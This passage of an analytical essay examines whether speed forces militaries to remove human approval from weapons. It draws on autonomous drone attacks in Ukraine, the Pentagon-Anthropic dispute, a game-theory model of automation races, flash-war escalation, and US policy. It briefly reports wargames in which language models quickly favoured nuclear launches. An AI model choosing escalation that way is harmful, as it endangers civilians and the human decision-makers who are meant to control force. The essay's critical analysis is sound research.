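It is harder to judge whether the tempo brought military success. By 10 March, according to Caine, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. Hitting launchers before they could move may well have contributed to the decline, although Iran may also have been saving its missiles. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated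 speed/scale with military victory". One war can't settle the matter, but this one weakens the wide form of the argument, in which the side that completes its engagements sooner wins.

### Why drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone

Armed drones in Ukraine look like a better case for machine speed, because many of them now steer themselves through the last part of an attack, which is called terminal guidance. The operator picks a target on the drone's video feed and locks the drone onto it. A small onboard computer then looks for the same shape in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture, even if the radio link fails.

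The link tends to fail at the end of the flight because of simple physics. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If the drone is $D$ from its operator and $d$ from an enemy jammer, and the two transmit with powers $P_o$ and $P_j$, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger than the operator's by a factor of

$$\frac{P_j}{P_o}\left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^2.$$

If the operator's transmitter and the jammer have equal power and are 10 km apart, their signals are equally strong at the midpoint. When the drone is 200 m from the jammer, the jammer's signal is about 2,400 times stronger than the operator's. The drone also descends as it attacks, so hills, trees and buildings obstruct the operator's signal.

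Reaction time plays little part in this. The operator has already chosen the target, and a drone flying at 30 m/s takes ten seconds to cover the last 300 m. Pilots routinely steer by hand over that distance when the link holds. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which would not help if pilots were too slow but lets them keep control until impact because nobody can jam it.

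Lock-on also makes the pilot's job easier. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian drone officer, named this as its benefit in RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* and said that a person still gives the command to strike. But as with the Merops interceptor, nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if a civilian walks up to the target.

Reaction time matters more for interceptor drones, because they meet their targets much faster. RBC-Ukraine describes a planned Ukrainian system whose interceptors would fly at up to 450 km/h. Against an attack drone approaching head-on at 180 km/h, an interceptor would close the last 300 m in 1.7 seconds, which is a good reason to leave the final steering to a computer. An operator can still choose the target earlier. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* describes a similar Ukrainian system in which an operator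 selects the target, authorises the attack and can abort it at any point.

Jamming affects navigation too. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably because Ukraine has disrupted satellite navigation so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that can navigate and finish an attack without a link could work without an operator if it were also allowed to choose the target.

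### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist, citing the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, reported that Ukrainian drones had attacked without operator control about two years earlier. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which retells the report, says that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut in about ten minutes. They then switched to a mode called "Terminator", searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and couldn't intervene.

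Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number of dead at two and adds the caution "if true". The public account rests on Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in showing what Ukrainian drones can do and spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised. Polozhukhno told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved, but he had no part in the test and couldn't confirm it.

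No video of the attack exists. The inspection could show what had been destroyed, but not what each drone had identified or whether any had attacked the wrong thing and missed. The account therefore gives no error rate, even if it is entirely accurate.

Speed can't explain why nobody supervised these drones. They took ten minutes to reach the area, at about the pace of a bicycle, and people had chosen the area before launch. That choice was the only human control, and its value depended on knowing that no civilians or Ukrainian soldiers were inside. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He also said that Ukraine had not used the method widely, because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

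### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its own target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper based this on the work of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

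The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model shaped like a small aeroplane, flying in a group of about six. None was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian experts said one computer was unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. They believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find the propane tanks there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

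Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars, but this doesn't establish what the computers did. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from these attacks, and their article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna and the radio silence don't show that the drone chose its own target, because a drone following a stored route to fixed coordinates would also have no antenna or signal. That claim depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined.

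If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, the operators could take as long as they liked to decide, because the target, a petrol station, was fixed. The designers probably left out the radio link because this made the drone harder to detect and impossible to jam through that link. The autonomy's contribution to the deaths is less clear. A pilot might have steered round the building, or seen people sheltering and turned away, or hit the tanks and killed more people. Those who sent the drone to a petrol station in a city had already accepted much of the risk to civilians.

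Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. The Bakhmut test is consistent with this claim. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal because some of the drones failed to explode and one had an unencrypted computer, but a drone that works as intended destroys its records when it explodes. An army that wanted to check its own autonomous attacks could make its drones send a last image before impact, though jamming would often block it.

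## Whether rivals force each other to automate

Jamming, more than slow human reactions, has taken operators out of the last part of many attacks in Ukraine. According to the broad version of the argument, speed will eventually do the same in most kinds of fighting, because an army that waits for people to approve its shots will lose to one that doesn't. This could happen even if every government involved would rather keep people in the decision.

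### Boyd's loop and hyperwar

Most versions of the argument start from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what it has observed), decides and acts. Military writers call this the OODA loop. Boyd had flown the F-86 in Korea, and he thought it did well against the MiG-15 partly because its canopy gave the pilot a better view and its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvres sooner. A pilot who gets through the loop faster changes the situation while his opponent is still reacting to the previous one, so the opponent's understanding of the situation becomes more out of date with each cycle.

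In Boyd's example, a pilot decides well because he has a better aircraft. Adams (2001) went much further in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, expecting weapons to become too fast, small and numerous, and battles too complex, for people to direct. He thought commanders might keep symbolic authority over events they could no longer follow.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, named this kind of fighting "hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online. Husain and Allen expected people to make very few decisions in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war". In a later talk, summarised by NSI, Allen said American leaders should make moving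 quickly through the OODA loop critical to their strategy. Husain had a commercial interest in this forecast because his company sold AI, but he and Allen also called for safer and more explainable systems in *AI Will Change War* (2021).

Some theorists in China's People's Liberation Army have made the same forecast. Elsa Kania, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), reported that they expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thought can no longer keep up with combat. She also found that the Chinese military valued cooperation between people and machines. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), Jacob Stokes said that none of the Chinese military's weapons then appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI, though that may have changed since.

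A force gains more by dropping human approval when approval takes up a larger share of the loop. Suppose a tank platoon needs three minutes to drive to a firing position and its commander needs 20 seconds to approve the shot. Dropping approval shortens the loop by 10%, from 200 seconds to 180. In a missile duel where everything else takes ten seconds, dropping the same 20-second approval shortens the loop by two-thirds. Boyd's theory therefore supports automation much more strongly for some weapons than for others.

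In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project recommends using AI to make commanders faster and disrupt the enemy's decisions, but expects the advantage to be relative and perhaps temporary. It considers AI most valuable for helping people understand a situation before they decide or approve. This is closer to Boyd's thinking than hyperwar is, because a force that misunderstands the situation gains little by acting on the mistake sooner. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* makes a similar point by quoting the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which says a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". Herr (2015) points out in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts have declared people obsolete in war before, and he thinks they exaggerated.

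### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the 90-second missile

Admiral Cooper recently made a version of this argument when he called for faster decisions during the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made another during a dispute with Anthropic, which did not allow the military to use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles headed for the United States. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), this happened in early December and concerned hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The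 Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a Washington Post story, a defence official places the exchange in January and describes a single intercontinental missile. Anthropic called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

Michael's later account supports Anthropic on that last point. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled that he put the missile case to the company and got an exception for it, then another for a drone swarm. He turned the exceptions down because he could not predict what the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. This doesn't settle what Amodei said in the first conversation, but it means the two sides did not disagree about missile defence by the end.

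In Michael's example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a person might not be able to make out the target, and that automatic fire would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". This is the narrow form of the argument, but Michael used it to support unrestricted terms, which would also cover the swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles he wants in order to compete with China. Justifying those systems requires the wide form of the argument, which the missile example doesn't support.

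A missile from China would take far longer than 90 seconds to reach the American mainland, so the 90-second figure must describe only part of the defence. Existing defences also compute their intercepts without a language model, and Michael doesn't explain in his published remarks what Claude would add. Amodei objected that current AI is not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, which concerns wrong shots ($\Delta_w$ in the earlier inequality), not the time available.

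### A choice between keeping and removing approval

The claim that rivals force each other to automate is easiest to examine as a game in which two rivals each choose whether to keep human approval or remove it. Let $G$ be what a side gains by being faster than its rival, and $L$ what the slower side loses. Let $A$ be the expected harm to each side from the extra mistakes that automating one force causes, including unintended wars. Each side's payoff is zero if both keep approval and $-2A$ if both remove it, because neither is then faster and each bears the harm from two automated forces.

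With $G=3$, $L=5$ and $A=2$, the payoffs are as follows, with one's own first and the rival's second:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| Remove approval | 1, −7 | −4, −4 |

If the rival keeps approval, a side does better by 1 if it removes its own. If the rival removes approval, a side does better by 3 if it does the same. Both sides therefore automate and get −4, although both would get 0 if both kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises here whenever $A$ is smaller than both $G$ and $L$.

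Removing approval improves a side's payoff by $G-A$ if the rival keeps it and by $L-A$ if the rival doesn't, so modest changes can produce quite different outcomes:

| Change to the example | Benefit of removing approval if the rival keeps it | Benefit if the rival removes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +3 | Both automate |
| Mistakes cost more ($A=4$) | −1 | +1 | Each copies what it expects of the other |
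| Mistakes cost much more ($A=6$) | −3 | −1 | Both keep approval |
| Speed matters less ($G=L=1$) | −1 | −1 | Both keep approval |
| Two automated forces also provoke each other, costing each side 4 more | +1 | −1 | One automates and the other holds back |

When $A$ is 4, a side should keep approval as long as it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Forecasts of hyperwar could then help cause it by persuading each side that the other will automate. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how the physicists developing the atomic bomb worried that a test might set the atmosphere on fire, and how they took such risks partly out of fear of a German bomb. The calculation behind the worry was flawed. The project had begun partly out of fear of Germany, but the first test, in July 1945, came after Germany had surrendered.

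Governments can change $G$ and $L$ without any agreement. Forces lose less by being slower if they can survive a first strike, get earlier warning, or have tools that speed up human approval. An agreement can also change the payoffs, but it needs a penalty that violators expect to face. In the original example, the expected penalty has to exceed 1 to stop a side from automating first. If inspectors would catch only one violation in ten, the penalty itself has to exceed 10. Violations would be difficult to detect because a ship looks the same from outside whether its guns are in automatic or manual mode, and the crew can switch modes in seconds.

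The numbers are invented, and the important question for any real weapon is which row it belongs in. A gun that fires only at missiles a few kilometres from its own ship might have an $A$ of 0.1. If both navies automate such guns, each loses 0.2, which is small compared with the benefit of saving ships. Nuclear command has an enormous $A$. The model also assumes that removing approval makes a force more effective, but $G$ might be negative for a force whose software is easy to deceive. The wide form of the argument holds only if $G$ and $L$ are large across war in general, and the campaign against Iran gives little reason to assume that faster targeting decides wars.

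### How speed could start a war nobody wanted

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, examined in *When Speed Kills* (2019) how faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices might affect arms races, crises and escalation (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). A country that fears losing at machine speed may feel it has to strike first. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) extends this concern to nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect a very fast conventional defeat might authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on a warning before any warhead has landed.

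Burgess Laird warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that autonomous weapons might miss a signal of restraint. A government that wants to stop a war may reduce its attacks and wait for a response, but weapons programmed to exploit every opening might treat the lull as a chance to advance. Laird also notes that getting inside the decision loop of a nuclear power is very different from doing so to Iraq or Serbia. The confusion Boyd wanted to cause may lead a nuclear-armed government to conclude that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons.

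The pause also has to reach the weapons. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre of CNAS asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said he thought nobody had a good answer. CNAS (2021) had already warned that handing control to machines could make a war harder to end even when competition made the handover seem necessary.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, explored these ideas in a wargame published in 2020. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to show resolve. The fighting escalated until people died, and Wong recalled that the game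 was different after that. The designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to escalation that the players didn't intend. It called the work exploratory, and the result is weak evidence about how often this would happen. The designers wanted to test whether fast machines escalate, and their assumptions about how the machines behave could have partly determined the result. RAND reports no matching game with slower, human-run forces, so the players might have escalated anyway. Even if the game were a fair sample, escalation in a single game is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of only one game in twenty.

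Later games haven't settled the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions one at King's College London in which many leading language models quickly favoured nuclear launches. The models might have chosen the same with a week to think, so the result doesn't show that speed caused the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players. They warn that such studies use few runs and leave too many variables uncontrolled. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical about "flash wars" and found that people remained central to decisions in a crisis.

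### The crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" in American share prices on 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% for no obvious reason, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss.

A joint inquiry by the two US market regulators, published that September, found that a large fund had been selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, using a program that sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and then resold them rapidly to one another. In one 14-second stretch these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading made the market look busy, which made the fund's program sell faster. The exchange's computer then stopped trading in the contract for five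 seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to rise.

In the crash, programs from different firms interacted to produce a result none of their owners wanted, and two automated forces might provoke each other in the same way. A very short pause was enough to break the cycle, but it worked because one exchange could stop every trader at once. Two navies have no shared authority that can stop them both, and a navy that pauses alone may be hit while it waits. Missile strikes also cannot be undone, while the exchanges were able to cancel thousands of the strangest trades afterwards.

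Other differences make war less prone to such spirals. Even the destroyer Carney had only 51 engagements in the Red Sea, compared with 27,000 contracts traded in 14 seconds. Missiles need time to fly and ships run out of them, so leaders may have minutes to intervene even if each decision to fire takes milliseconds. The analogy fits cyberattacks and jamming better, because they are quick and cheap to repeat.

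One side can still build a pause into its own weapons, for instance by making them stop after five shots until an officer restarts them. This protects against a runaway exchange, but in a real saturation attack the sixth missile may get through before the officer restarts them.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov later said he didn't expect a real American attack to begin with only five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either.

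Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. He worries that a future officer might be less willing to doubt an AI system, or that a country confident in its software might not post an officer at all. Developers would have to train such software mostly on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. Wiener saw the same problem with machines trained on war games.

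Petrov's case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted an attack of five missiles with no radar confirmation. He had minutes to think, so his case doesn't show what a person would do with six seconds. A programmer could also have made his reasoning a rule that five launches without radar confirmation don't count as an attack, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

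Disbelieving a warning can also be fatal, as it was on HMS Sheffield. The two cases differ mainly in how dangerous it was to wait. Five warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so Moscow had time to wait for better evidence, but a ship that waits to confirm a sea-skimming missile may sink.

### When faster machines calm a crisis

The best reply to these fears, also from Horowitz, is that faster detection can give leaders more time. Suppose a missile from a submarine will arrive in ten minutes, staff need four minutes to confirm the warning, and sending out orders takes three. The leader then has three minutes to decide. Software that halves the confirmation time raises that to five.

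The leader benefits only if the faster warning is about as reliable as the slower one. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a missile warning in Korea would already pass through automated processing and several data links before reaching anyone with the power to decide. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives a hacker another place to interfere with it.

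Horowitz expects most armed forces to be careful, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to control any use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep people involved in nuclear decisions. He mainly predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. In the model, that confidence lowers $L$. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet, and treats Russia as a possible exception because it has talked of uncrewed nuclear weapons.

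The Soviet Perimeter system shows how hard it can be to tell whether an automated system makes nuclear war more or less likely. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A sensor error could therefore have caused a disaster. But the system could also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait during an alarm, since they knew that someone would retaliate even if they were killed. Researchers still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

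Automatic interception can calm a crisis more directly, by preventing deaths. In the RAND game, the players' attitude changed when people were killed. If a ship shoots down a stray missile, its government has less to avenge. But a larger defence may alarm the other side. Laird expects Russia to see American autonomous weapons, backed by missile defences, as a threat to its nuclear forces, which would give it a reason to use those forces early. A Phalanx gun protects one ship and doesn't threaten any country's nuclear arsenal, but interceptors in orbit that could stop most of a rival's missiles would reduce one side's $L$ while raising the other's.

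## What human control can mean when there is no time to intervene

A navy forced by a rival's missiles to switch its guns to automatic still has some control over what they hit. Its officers can narrow the list of targets before turning the guns on, try to veto a shot, or switch the guns off after a mistake. How useful each option is depends on what the officers can know in the time available and what they can still change.

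### A third of a second, six seconds and eighty

A grenade fired from 100 metres reaches a tank in about a third of a second, which is too fast for the crew to approve or veto the Trophy protection system's shot at the grenade. The commander has to act on what he knows beforehand, such as roughly where the enemy is and whether friendly infantry are close to the tank. After a shot, he can look at what the fragments hit and decide whether to leave Trophy on.

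The fast missile left a ship's crew six seconds to decide if they wanted time for a second shot. An operator who has followed the track since it crossed the horizon could approve a shot in that time. One who has just looked up at an alarm probably couldn't, since drivers in the laboratory needed 7 to 12 seconds merely to work out where the cars around them were. Little new evidence arrives in six seconds, and there is no time to ask another ship, so the operator depends almost entirely on what he already knew, such as whether any friendly aircraft were due back.

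A crew with 80 seconds, about what the slow missile allowed, can check the track against known flights, make a radio call, ask another ship what it sees and still change its mind. That makes approval practical for one missile, but if twelve arrive together, an operator who spends the full 80 seconds on the first will be too late for most of the others.

| | A third of a second | 6 seconds | 80 seconds |
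|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The weapon never fires in time | Possible if the operator already understands the track | Practical for one target or a few |
| Veto | No effect on the first shot | Works if the operator was already suspicious | Works if the weapon waits and the displays are right |
| Advance limits | The only control over the first shot | The main control | Reduce what the operator has to check |
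| Stopping afterwards | Can prevent the next shot | Can prevent the next shot | Can prevent the next shot |

### When a veto makes no difference

A veto is nominal if the weapon would do exactly the same thing with no one at the console. This can happen if the weapon fires too soon after showing its target. The operator has only the time between those two events to veto the shot, and this can be much shorter than the decision window. Against a slow missile, it might be six seconds of an 80-second window.

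The other way is that the operator has time but sees nothing wrong. A rough model separates the two. Suppose an operator needs at least one second to see the target and press the button, and on top of that takes $m$ seconds on average to realise that something is wrong, with the realisation equally likely to come at any moment. Let $V$ be the veto time in seconds, and $d$ the share of the weapon's mistakes that the operator could recognise from the displays at all. For $V$ above one second, the share of mistakes the operator stops is

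$$s = d\left(1-e^{-(V-1)/m}\right).$$

If $m$ is 10 seconds and $d$ is one half, the operator stops none of the mistakes in a third of a second, about 20% in six seconds and 50% in 80 seconds. More time adds almost nothing after that, because the remaining mistakes are like that of the Iranian crew whose misaligned launcher showed the wrong heading for an airliner. A camera or a working transponder query would raise $d$.

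Operators can also veto correct shots. In 1,000 automatic engagements, suppose 990 are against real missiles and 10 are against harmless objects. With six seconds to intervene, the operator in this example stops two of the ten mistakes. If he also stops 1% of the correct shots, about ten missiles get through. The veto is then worth having only if a wrong shot is at least about five times as bad as a missed missile. Counting deaths alone, that could be true if the wrong shot hits an airliner with 290 people on board and the missed missile kills 37 sailors, but it is very unlikely to be true if the gun's usual mistake is to shoot down a friendly drone.

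Navies could measure how well an operator's veto works by inserting false targets into exercises without telling the operators. They could then count how many engagements of false targets the operators stop in time, and how many engagements of real targets they stop by mistake. If operators stopped none of 50 engagements of false targets, and the exercise was realistic, the veto would probably stop fewer than 6% of such engagements in service.

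A nominal veto can also do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The Army board came close to this when it wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer for not stopping an interceptor in flight. A government that calls a weapon "supervised" because of such a veto may also see less need to test it or restrict its use.

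### Limits and the settings they depend on

People can set advance limits while they still have hours to think, so this form of control works even against the grenade. But it depends on how often something harmless will meet the weapon's criteria. Let $r$ be the number of such objects that appear per square kilometre per hour, $A$ the area the weapon covers and $t$ the hours it stays active. The expected number of wrong targets is

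$$rAt.$$

A gun that reaches 2 km covers 12.6 square kilometres. If one harmless object per hour meets the gun's targeting criteria in every 10,000 square kilometres, the gun will find a wrong target about once in 800 hours. Under the same conditions, a munition that searches 160 square kilometres for ten hours will find an average of 0.16 wrong targets per flight. Cutting the flight to one hour reduces that to 0.016.

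These numbers depend on the estimate of $r$. If an airline reroutes its flights, or families start to flee along a road, $r$ might rise a hundredfold. The gun would then find a wrong target every eight hours, and the munition would find about 16 per flight. Only a limit on the number of engagements would still contain the harm. Advance limits therefore need a predictable setting, because the people who write them rely on $r$ staying close to what they assumed.

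A setting can be crowded and still be predictable in this sense. Almost nothing harmless flies at a tank at 300 m/s, so $r$ for Trophy is close to zero even in a city, and the main danger is to people near the explosion. A weapon that targets trucks has no such advantage. Narrower criteria lower $r$, but they also make the weapon easier to evade. For example, if a ship's gun ignores anything slower than 250 m/s, an attacker can send something slower.

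Time limits on an automatic mode help because they force someone to look again. A crew that has to renew the mode every hour checks the air picture 24 times a day. But the check depends on an accurate picture, and the crew of Gettysburg would have renewed the permission while believing that all the friendly jets had landed.

Stopping a system afterwards covers some of the cases that nobody foresaw, but only after at least one wrong shot. If a faulty system fires every five seconds and people take 22 seconds from the first shot to notice, agree and switch it off, it will have fired five times. A limit of two engagements would stop it after two, even if nobody noticed the fault. People also need a working link to stop a system, so they can't stop a jammed drone. Its designers can only build in a timer that makes it destroy or disable itself.

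### Whether judgement has to come at the last moment

Elke Schwarz thinks that shortening the time horizon defeats meaningful control altogether. She argues that a person working inside a fast AI system gradually loses the room to act as a moral agent, because the system's speed and its way of sorting the world leave little to deliberate about. The comparison above supports her view of approval and veto when there are six seconds or less to act. It supports her much less clearly on limits set in advance, since an officer who writes a firing rule in port has plenty of time to deliberate. A defender of her view could answer that a rule about a class of objects is never a judgement about a particular one. This objection matters a great deal if the object may be a person, but hardly at all if it is a grenade.

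Mary Cummings draws nearly the opposite lesson from human limits under time pressure. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argued that governments should focus less on keeping an operator in place and more on certifying the weapon. People would establish beforehand that the target is legitimate and, through much more demanding tests than are usual now, that the weapon can reliably find and recognise it. She doesn't assume that weapons would pass, and has often criticised how badly computer vision copes with unfamiliar scenes.

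Certification puts human effort where there is time for it, but it requires a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fires at fewer than one in 1,000 harmless objects, testers need about 3,000 encounters with harmless objects in which it never fires. Those encounters have to resemble the ones the weapon will meet in use, which again raises the problem of predicting $r$. An update to the recognition software may also mean repeating the tests.

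Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, goes further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired, and Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before machines follow the laws of war better than they do. The Vincennes inquiry and the automation-bias experiments are good evidence for his description of people. His claim about machines is still a prediction, and it may come true for recognising missiles long before it does for recognising civilians.

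People and machines can also have the same average error rate but differ in how often their errors happen together. Suppose each of 100 ships has a crew with an independent 1% chance of shooting at an airliner on a given day. The fleet should expect one such shot a day. If the ships instead run identical software with a 1% daily chance of a flaw that makes them all shoot, the average is still one a day, but all 100 ships shoot on the same day, on average once every 100 days. A fleet commander might reasonably prefer the crews, or at least want someone able to switch off every gun at once.

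Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think different weapons need different standards of human control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they use a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In the first four steps, a person deliberates about each target, chooses from a list the computer provides, approves the computer's choice, or has a short time to veto it. In the fifth, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. They would require the stricter kinds of control by default and allow looser ones only as exceptions that states have agreed on. A veto could be enough for a purely defensive system that fires at objects, such as Iron Dome.

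Under the graded scheme, the person has three jobs: to prevent a malfunction from becoming a disaster, to be answerable for the attack, and to make sure that a moral agent decides about human life. This list is useful for seeing which parts of human control are still possible in a third of a second. The tank commander can't do the first job once the grenade is in the air, but he can still answer for having switched the system on among civilians. The scheme's weakness is that one weapon can belong in several grades. Phalanx fires at missiles, helicopters and small boats, and a crew can change its mode in seconds, so the grade would have to depend on how the crew uses the gun.

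Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants states to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and ensure that people can supervise them effectively and intervene in time. It repeated its call for the two bans in November 2026, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

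Soldiers are lawful targets in war, so the ban on targeting people needs a reason beyond protecting civilians. The Red Cross gives an ethical reason, that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Another reason is that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded in a moment, after which it is illegal to attack him, while nothing a missile does makes it illegal to attack. Limits written an hour earlier can't take a surrender into account. Even in a massed infantry assault, people on foot approach far more slowly than missiles, so there is usually still time for a human to approve an attack. A crewed helicopter is a harder case because it is an object with people inside.

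Others would drop the language of loops and ask whether a person used proper judgement when ordering the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that human judgement over force requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. Deveraux similarly proposes defining human judgement across the whole engagement.

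This view describes older weapons correctly. Nobody can call back a shell, but the person who orders the gun to fire is still plainly in control of it. The view also doesn't count merely watching as control. But an order to use force can cover one missile in the next 30 seconds or everything in a large area for ten hours, and requiring "judgement" sets no limit on how much an order may cover. The quantity $rAt$ is thousands of times larger for the second order. Anyone who drops the requirement for a human in the loop therefore needs to replace it with strict limits on area, duration and targets, which is close to what the Red Cross proposes for weapons that attack objects.

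### The American exemption for urgent defence

American policy has made special allowances for time pressure since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Its purpose, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding.

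Supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need that senior review, if they protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle. They still have to pass legal review and testing. This is the narrow form of the speed argument turned into a rule, and it fits Phalanx, Patriot and Trophy. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, with some changes to this part:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
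|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks, except for selecting humans as targets | Exempt against the same attacks, for "materiel targets" |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt for materiel targets, with no mention of time-critical attacks |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe consistent with what commanders intend | The same, plus geographic area and other constraints |

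Officials played down the revision. Breaking Defense quotes a description of it as "not a major policy change" and a reminder that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Garamone (2023), in the official account *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, says the core stayed the same. The Pentagon set up a working group to help with the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

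That is mostly fair, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles goes further than the 2012 one. If a defence protects a drone boat, failing to fire loses equipment rather than a crew, so $L_{\text{miss}}$ is much lower, while a wrong shot may be just as bad. The newer exemption still requires supervision, but it doesn't require urgency or lives at stake, both of which the 2012 exemption relied on.

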